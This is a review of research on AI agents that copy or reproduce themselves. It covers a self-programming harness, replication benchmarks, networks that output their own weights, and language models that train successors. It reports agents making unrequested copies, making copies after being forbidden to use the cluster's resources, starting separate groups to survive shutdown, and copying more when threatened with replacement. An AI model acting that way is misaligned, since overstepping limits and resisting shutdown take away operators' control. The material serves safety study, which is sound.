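In most agents, the harness decides which earlier text the model receives at each step. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026), the model decides this instead. Its answer is a program, which the harness runs. That program can run commands, assemble a new text and call the model again with it. The model continues the text, and the harness runs the result as the next program.

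The text of the program is therefore also the agent's record of what it has done so far, and to pass the record on, the program needs access to its own source. O'Connor designed a dialect of LISP called SPELL that provides it. The expression

`(quine name expr)`

stores the whole expression, including the word `quine`, under the chosen name and then evaluates `expr`. By this definition, the 11 characters `(quine x x)` evaluate to `(quine x x)`. Under the usual rules this is cheating, because the interpreter supplies the text, as in Jones's extended language. O'Connor wanted a practical tool, and an agent gains nothing from rebuilding its own text the hard way.

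Running one's own history causes a problem that ordinary quines don't have. The second program begins with the text of the first, including its commands and its call to the model. If the harness ran all of it again, it would repeat every command, reach the old call and never get any further. So SPELL runs only the last expression that contains such commands. Once the agent adds a new one, the previous one no longer runs, but later programs can still read or copy its text.

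O'Connor also proves that an agent which runs the model's answer as a program can move to any of its possible states in one step. Any state is itself a program waiting for a call to the model, so the answer can quote that program, and running the answer puts the agent in that state. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's similar claim, that a self-editing program can reach every possible source, failed because the program's stored instructions already determine all its successors. O'Connor's proof avoids this problem because the model's answer comes from outside the program and can be any text. The theorem doesn't show that a model will write the answer needed to reach a given state.

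In practice, the models mostly used SPELL to shorten their own record. O'Connor gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 300 programming tasks from a benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. It solved 171 with SPELL, using about 51 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), and 172 with Codex, OpenAI's own harness, using about 156 million. Much of the saving came from dropping the results of earlier commands. Anything a program leaves out is also missing from its successor, unless the agent has saved it in a file.

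A SPELL program copies and edits only the agent's text. The weights, the inference code and the interpreter stay where they are.

### Tests of copying by agents

Researchers have tested several of the steps an agent would need to copy itself, but they disagree about what the copy must include.

*RepliBench*, which the British government's AI Security Institute released in 2025, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the weights, installing them on other computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping the copies running. It has 20 families of tasks. In one of them, an agent must set up a copy on another machine that can then do the same. The institute tested seven models. With ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine in their hardest versions. The models struggled to pass identity checks, get past realistic protection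 of the weights and set up lasting installations. The institute cautions that success on every separate task would not prove that a model could perform the whole sequence. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results are now of historical interest.

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) uses five tasks to test whether AI agents can copy their own code. The simplest is to duplicate the code in the agent's working folder, and the hardest is to copy it into a neighbouring container, an isolated environment on the same network. Eight models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. These results are little evidence that an agent can copy itself whole, because two of the tasks accept a harmless command or script in place of a copy, and the agents copied only a small program that calls a model elsewhere. The containers had about one gigabyte of disk space, far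 too little for the weights of a large model.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (September 2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues studied whether agents would make copies without being told to. They tested 18 models, three of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of 21 agents. Each agent ran as a service on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines, and had ten trials at each of two tasks.

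In the first task, too many requests slowed the service down, and the agent had to restore normal speed, for which three running instances were enough. In the second, an automatic process kept shutting down instances, and the agent had to keep the service available. Adding instances to the existing group did not help for long, so the agent had to start a separate group. The table shows the percentage of trials with each result for six of the agents.

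| Model | Overload: made a copy | Overload: made too many | Shutdown: made a copy | Shutdown: started a separate group | Shutdown: made too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 50 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 100 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 30 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
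| Llama-3.1-8b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the 21 agents made at least one copy in every overload trial, and three never made any. In the shutdown task, 14 never started a separate group that met the requirements. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that an agent's ability to copy itself does not predict whether it will make too many copies. Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 both made copies in every overload trial, but only Qwen made too many.

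A human operator would also add instances to an overloaded service, so making a copy is not in itself a sign that anything has gone wrong. A variant of the task gives better evidence because it forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then made copies in 20% of trials instead of 90%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made none. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial, according to the paper's figures, although Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models stopped. Telling o4-mini that failure would lead to its replacement raised its rate from 20% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues see a worrying tendency in this, but with ten trials the increase is only one more trial in which the model made a copy.

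These agents copy themselves without reading their own code. They use a command such as `kubectl scale` to make Kubernetes start more instances from a stored image, a package of the files needed to run the program. If a running agent has edited its own files, a new instance normally starts without those edits. A quine whose code part has been edited also produces the original program, but the agent's original comes from the stored image rather than from the running program.

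*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) prints the commands of an agent that did this. The agent looked up the name of its own image and used it to start a separate group called `replica-close-backup`. On replication, the report repeats the results of the 21 agents in the shutdown task rather than running a second test, although its other chapters examine newer models such as GPT-5.2.

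In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that the open model Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy of itself in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B did so in 19%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and GPT-5.4 in 33%, but these closed models installed Qwen's weights rather than their own.

### When a copy is the same agent

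Zhang and colleagues define self-replication as deploying a complete replica, including the weights, the application code and the environment in which they run. The closed models in their study did not replicate by that definition, because the new instances contained only the agent's code and configuration and called the same model over the internet. Zhang and colleagues count these instances anyway because they still use network capacity and are just as hard to supervise. That is reasonable for someone who manages the cluster, but the difference is large for someone who wants to stop the agent. If the company running the model switches it off, all these instances stop working at once, whereas copies with their own weights continue.

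An AI agent is most clearly a copy of another when their files are identical. Even then, the two may answer the same question differently, because inference code often chooses at random among likely continuations. If the random numbers count as part of the input, the copies behave the same way. Their files stay identical only until the agents start work, when each adds different notes to its memory.

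Compressing a model's weights into an ordinary archive file loses nothing, because unpacking it restores every weight exactly. More often, people save space by rounding the weights. Storing each of 72 billion weights in four bits instead of 16 reduces the file from 144 gigabytes to 36, but many different originals would round to the same file, so nobody can recover the original from it. The rounded model usually behaves much like the original but is not functionally equivalent to it. If the rounded model then copies its own file, the copy is exact, so later generations lose nothing more.

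A different model in the same harness is a weaker kind of copy, even with the same prompts and memory. Zhang and colleagues gave all their agents the same simple harness, and the share of overload trials with too many copies still ranged from 0% to 100%. Liu and colleagues tested this more directly with OpenClaw, a harness that keeps an agent's basic instructions in a file called SOUL, which the agent can edit. For 48 hours, agents with different models read and wrote posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and some rewrote their SOUL files in response. The team then took a SOUL file rewritten by an agent using the model MiniMax-M2.1 and gave it to agents using other models.

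All four models in the test now had the same instructions. Liu and colleagues exposed them to 30 web pages with hidden commands meant to hijack an agent. The attacks succeeded on no pages against MiniMax-M2.1, four against DeepSeek-V3.2, and ten against each of two Qwen models. The new file did have an effect, since 16 pages had hijacked one of the Qwen models under its old instructions. But an agent that copies only its SOUL file passes on a small part of its behaviour.

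Changing an agent's harness while keeping its weights also changes its behaviour. On AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps, O'Connor found that GPT-5.4 solved 63.2% of the tasks with Codex and 42.1% with SPELL. A full copy of an agent therefore needs both its weights and its harness.

### Returning to an earlier version

An agent that edits its own files has the same weakness as the modified program that reads its own file to copy itself. Each version copies its current contents, and the earlier version is lost unless someone or something has saved it.

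The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system from 2025, solves this with an archive. A coding agent edits the code of its own harness, while the weights of its model stay the same. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and, unlike the original Gödel machine, requires no proofs. It saves the versions that still work, and the next round of edits can start from any of them. If a line of changes brings no improvement, the system can go back several generations. O'Connor mentions an earlier system, ADAS, in which one agent designs harnesses for others and adds them to a similar archive.

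The program with the stored number `o`, which could print its original on request, had to carry the information needed to do so through every version. An archive keeps earlier versions outside the agent, so the archive grows with each saved version and the current agent need not contain anything about its ancestors. Saving a harness takes little space because it is a modest amount of code. If an agent changed its own weights, each saved version of a 72-billion-weight model would take up to 144 gigabytes. In either case, the earlier versions are safe only if the agent cannot overwrite the archive.

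## Language models that reproduce by training a successor

An AI agent with access to its weight file can copy the file. Without that access, a neural network would have to output the weights itself, as a quine prints its source.

### Networks that output their own weights

Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, trained a small network to do this. A network passes numbers through a series of layers, and the weights determine how strongly each number in one layer affects each number in the next. If the last layer receives 100 numbers and outputs 10, that layer alone has 1,000 weights, so a network cannot output all its weights at once. Chang and Lipson's network instead takes the position of one weight as input and outputs that weight's value. (An earlier Python example did the same with the characters of its source.) If f is the function the network computes, it is a quine when

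f(c) = the weight at position c, for every position c

The network had 20,100 weights. Chang and Lipson summed the squared errors for all the weights, so an exact quine would score zero. The score was 90.16 before training and 32.10 after 100 rounds of ordinary training. Progress is slow because every change to the weights also changes the values the network has to output. Chang and Lipson reached 0.86 by alternating training with "regeneration", which replaces every weight with the network's own output for it. The typical error per weight was then 0.0065, about a tenth of its starting value.

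A low score can be misleading, because a network whose weights are all zero outputs zero for every position. It is an exact quine that computes nothing, much like the empty program. Regeneration without training quickly led to all-zero weights. Chang and Lipson report that the weights in their best network were of ordinary size, so it had learned something less trivial, but it still reproduced them only approximately. *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (2022) uses the term ε-fixpoint for a network that reproduces its own weights closely enough.

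The network also relied on a fixed table of random numbers to turn each position into input for the first layer. The table had about two million entries, 100 for each of 20,100 positions, and the network reproduced none of them. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) objects more generally that such networks depend on outside machinery for training and copying.

Reproduction also competed with other tasks. A second network learned both to output its weights and to recognise handwritten digits. It recognised 90.41% of the digits, while an identical network trained only on digits recognised 96.33%. Further training made it better at digits and worse at reproducing itself. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) reports that copying errors made later generations of these networks lose their second skill. Randazzo and colleagues reduced the problem in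 2021 by training networks to produce nearly the same offspring even after small changes to their own weights.

### A genome that trains the next model

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) has models output a text, called the genome, instead of their weights. Like von Neumann's tape, the genome has two uses. It runs as a program that builds and trains a new model, and it is also the training data, so the new model learns to output the same text. Pedersen and colleagues describe a forerunner from 2024, in which networks learned to copy a string that specified their design.

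A surrounding system, which Hintze calls the box, carries out each generation:

1. The box runs the genome S as a Python program in an empty folder. S has to write a second program, the trainer, to a file called `runme.py`.
2. The box runs the trainer on a file that contains S. The trainer sets up a network with random weights, trains it to continue the prompt "Let there be life!" with S, and saves it as `offspring.model`.
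3. The box gives the new model this prompt and collects its answer one byte at a time. The answer is the next genome.

In the third step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next byte, and the box picks one at random according to those probabilities. A well-trained model gives the correct byte almost all the probability, but the box occasionally picks a wrong one, and these errors are the mutations.

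The box supplies the Python interpreter, a library for neural networks, computing time, the file containing S, and the random choice of bytes. It does not let programs use the network, start other processes, write outside their own folder or read other models' folders. The last restriction stops a program from copying its parent's weight file.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that Hintze used as a coding agent, wrote the first genome, which has 1,791 bytes. The genome builds a network with 1,185,409 weights, more than 600 for each byte that the network has to memorise. Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and collected 20 offspring genomes from each model. The three models produced 14, 15 and 14 exact copies. The other 17 genomes contained wrong bytes, and none of them worked. In one, `offspring.model` had become `ox.tering.model`, so the trainer saved the new model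 under a name that the box did not look for.

Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments to the genome to see whether offspring inherit harmless changes. In one offspring, "ever" became "evs." in a comment. All 20 of that model's offspring had the same change, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them.

### Which object the cycle reproduces

The cycle reproduces the genome, in most cases exactly, but not the weights. The trainer starts from random weights, so two models trained on the same genome normally end up with different ones. Both usually output the same text, though one may make more errors than the other. Chang and Lipson's network instead reproduces its weights, but only approximately.

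Let G(S) be the text that the box obtains by running S, training a model and collecting its answer. An exact copy satisfies

G(S) = S

This resembles the equation for a quine, run(q) = q, but G includes training and random choices, so the equation holds only some of the time. For the first genome, it held in 43 of 60 cases (72%).

The genome is not itself a quine, because running it produces a trainer that reads the genome's text, S, from a file, which the usual rules for quines forbid. By the recursion theorem, someone could write a genome that rebuilds its own text and passes it to the trainer, so the file is convenient but not necessary. The text must still pass through a model's weights, because the next generation receives only what the model outputs.

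The fatal mutations suggest that the box does not do all the copying, unlike the interpreter in Bratley and Millo's language L, because a few wrong bytes in the code stop reproduction even though the box stays the same. But the comments are copied whatever they contain, just as the Python program that prints its own file copies any comment added to it.

### Which language models could write a genome

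Opus 5.5 also wrote a prompt that explains the box's rules without giving a solution, and Hintze tried it on 34 models. Each model had up to five attempts per conversation and received the box's report after every failure. A genome counted as working only if its offspring also reproduced.

| Models | Number tested | Wrote a working genome |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 9 | GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, Laguna S 2.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nemotron 3.5 Super |
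| Open models with 14 to 32 billion weights | 7 | Qwen3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B |
| Models with up to 30 billion weights, run locally with each weight rounded to four bits | 18 | none |

Of the other four flagship models, Grok 4.7 produced plans but no code, Nemotron 3 Ultra failed, and a third was unavailable. The fourth, Opus 5.5, had written all the other genomes in the study as a coding agent, but its provider's content filter blocked this request.

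Three of the seven successful genomes fix the random numbers used in training. On the same computer, training the offspring may therefore repeat the calculation that produced the parent and give identical weights, although no model reads or outputs its weights.

Hintze concludes that writing a genome takes a capable model, and that models small enough to run locally cannot yet do it. The second conclusion is less secure because the local models with more than 8 billion weights had only one conversation each, compared with ten for the smaller ones, and rounding may have weakened the larger models. Qwen3.6 27B succeeded in its one conversation and Qwen3.8 27B failed, but the difference could easily be chance.

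### Selection on copying and on other tasks

Almost every change to the first genome's code was fatal, so selection had little to improve. Hintze therefore used another genome that copied itself less accurately, with only about 5.5% of its offspring being exact copies, but that had 48 "genes". Each gene is a comment line with a small sum, such as `#~ r=r-10`. The trainer adds these up to set the size of the network and the length and speed of training, so damage to one line changes a setting slightly instead of breaking the program.

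In a population of 100, each model could use 40 trillion arithmetic operations. If training took C trillion and each offspring cost one trillion, the model produced

k = 40 − C, rounded down

offspring, or none if C was above 40. The box then drew the next generation at random from all the offspring. It gave no marks for accuracy, but inaccurate copies usually could not reproduce. After 16 generations, 92% of the offspring were exact copies. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited the same two mutations, each of which had deleted a line break and so disabled two genes. One mutation made the network wider and the other made it learn faster.

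This was a single population, so it shows that selection can improve copying but not how reliably it does so. An earlier run failed because it chose parents by how little compute they used in training. A mutant that hardly trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

Hintze also tested selection for something other than copying. One genome carried a table of 64 letters that controlled a player in a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The trainer mutated only these letters. Hintze kept the best-scoring offspring that could still reproduce, and after 107 steps, or 75 minutes on one graphics card, the player was perfect. An ordinary program that mutated the table without a language model improved about as fast.

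Text decayed when selection did not depend on it. Another genome carried 100 facts as questions and answers, and its first model answered all 100. After 300 steps, 26 fact lines had changed and the model at that point answered 84. In a third lineage, a story shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282.

### Weights as the genome

Hintze then reversed the roles. The model's text was now a program that copied the model's weights, changed a few at random and saved the result. Offspring inherited the weights but not the text, so a wrong byte in the text could spoil one copy, but only a change in the weights could pass to later generations.

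He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations, and selected for success at the block game. The average score rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, and no population came close to the perfect player. Most mutations that affected the text damaged the copying code.

At the highest mutation rate, about one weight changed per copy. Of the 100 populations, 75 died out and 12 stopped changing. In those 12, the characters `#0` had appeared in the middle of the line that mutates the weights. They turned the rest of the line into a comment, so the program copied the weights exactly. This gave it an advantage because none of its offspring carried new damage. When Hintze barred exact copies from reproducing, all 80 further populations died out.

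### Teaching a child what its parent knows

The models so far had learned little beyond their own genome. Hintze's last experiment used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a real language model with 0.6 billion weights. Its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens of text, far too many to fit in a genome.

The 14,258-byte genome therefore contains instructions for teaching a child model. One program collects text from the parent, and another trains the child, which starts with random weights, to match the parent's probabilities for each next token. The child also trains on the genome at intervals. The parent, Qwen3-0.6B, is too small to write such a genome, so Hintze first fine-tuned it to output this one.

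The largest child learned from about two billion tokens:

| Test | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Facts answered correctly, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Attempts at easy Python tasks that succeeded | 81% | 39% |
| Attempts at medium Python tasks that succeeded | 64% | 14% |
| Attempts at hard Python tasks that succeeded | 34% | 0% |

On seven standard benchmarks, the child kept 36% of its parent's advantage over guessing. It was far better at copying the genome. Of 16 offspring genomes, 11 were exact copies and two more were viable, meaning that they ran and wrote the right two programs. This is a weaker test than training a model from the genome.

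Hintze trained one grandchild, on 100 million tokens, and it had no viable offspring. A first-generation child with the same amount of training also had none, so the short training is enough to explain the failure. But nobody has yet shown that a real language model can sustain a line of descent this way.

Training the two-billion-token child took about three days on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, or two days on a more powerful H200, which costs $100 to $200 to rent for that time. Hintze estimates that a ten-billion-token child would take 10 to 16 days, and 100 of them about four and a half years on one RTX 5090. He writes that each would know about two thirds of what its parent knows. This roughly matches his projection for facts, in which the child answers 57 questions correctly and the parent 79. On the benchmarks, however, his preferred curve levels off at 41% of the parent's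 advantage, no matter how long the child trains. A straight line fits those results equally well, so the ceiling is uncertain.

Hintze concludes from this that teaching is technically and economically infeasible for a large model at present, though he did not test a larger one. The smallest model that wrote a working genome has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. If the cost per token grows in proportion, a child taught with two billion tokens would cost roughly $4,500 to $9,000. If the number of tokens also had to grow 45-fold, the cost would be roughly $200,000 to $400,000. A hobbyist could not afford a population of such children, but a large company could.

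Two stronger objections are that the child is of poor quality and that copying the parent's weight file takes almost no computation. The training program has to run the parent to obtain its probabilities, and anyone who can do that on their own machine has the weight file and can copy it exactly.

### Whether exact copying rules out evolution

Hintze argues that a model that copies its weight file exactly can replicate but cannot evolve, because evolution needs heritable differences. *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* states the same principle for bacteria. If the population starts out mixed, selection can still favour some models over others, but without new variation it eventually has no differences left to act on.

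The argument holds only if offspring inherit only the file and nothing alters it between copies. Pedersen and colleagues' networks also begin by copying the parent exactly. The parent then generates random changes, which the system adds to the copy. In one test, the networks had to balance a pole on a cart, and the researchers swapped left and right at generation 600. The population returned to nearly its best performance within a few generations.

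AI agents can also pass on changes outside their weights. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports a test in which copies of Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by their predecessors, and their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. The changes were inherited, but the report mentions no selection between competing lineages. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for risk assessments to cover the surrounding agent system as well as the model.

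Hintze proposes, but did not test, a model that copies its weights and then fine-tunes the copy on texts that it inherits and varies. He calls this Lamarckian, after the theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquire, and doubts that it would count as Darwinian evolution. But a population of such models could meet his three requirements for Darwinian evolution, which are reproduction, heritable variation and differences in reproductive success, because none of them specifies where the variation comes from.

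He also argues that selection tends to push mutation rates down, and that a language model can lower its own rate to zero. According to *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model*, organisms cannot, because chemistry sets a lower limit and ever more accurate copying takes too much energy and time. The 12 populations that stopped mutating show that programs can reach zero. But they all had the highest of the four mutation rates, and a design in which most of the mutations that had an effect broke the copying code. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* notes that harmful mutations do their damage immediately while useful ones help later, and cites experiments in which new or changing environments favoured higher rates.

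A designer can also prevent the mutation rate from reaching zero. Pedersen and colleagues' system always adds a little noise to the changes, even if a network has reduced its mutation rate to zero. Hintze's box fixes how randomly it picks bytes, and he writes that a model can then change its mutation rate only by memorising its genome better or worse. But two genomes in his study, by GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, get around this by multiplying the model's output scores by 16 and 20 respectively before the box turns them into probabilities, which makes a wrong byte extremely unlikely.
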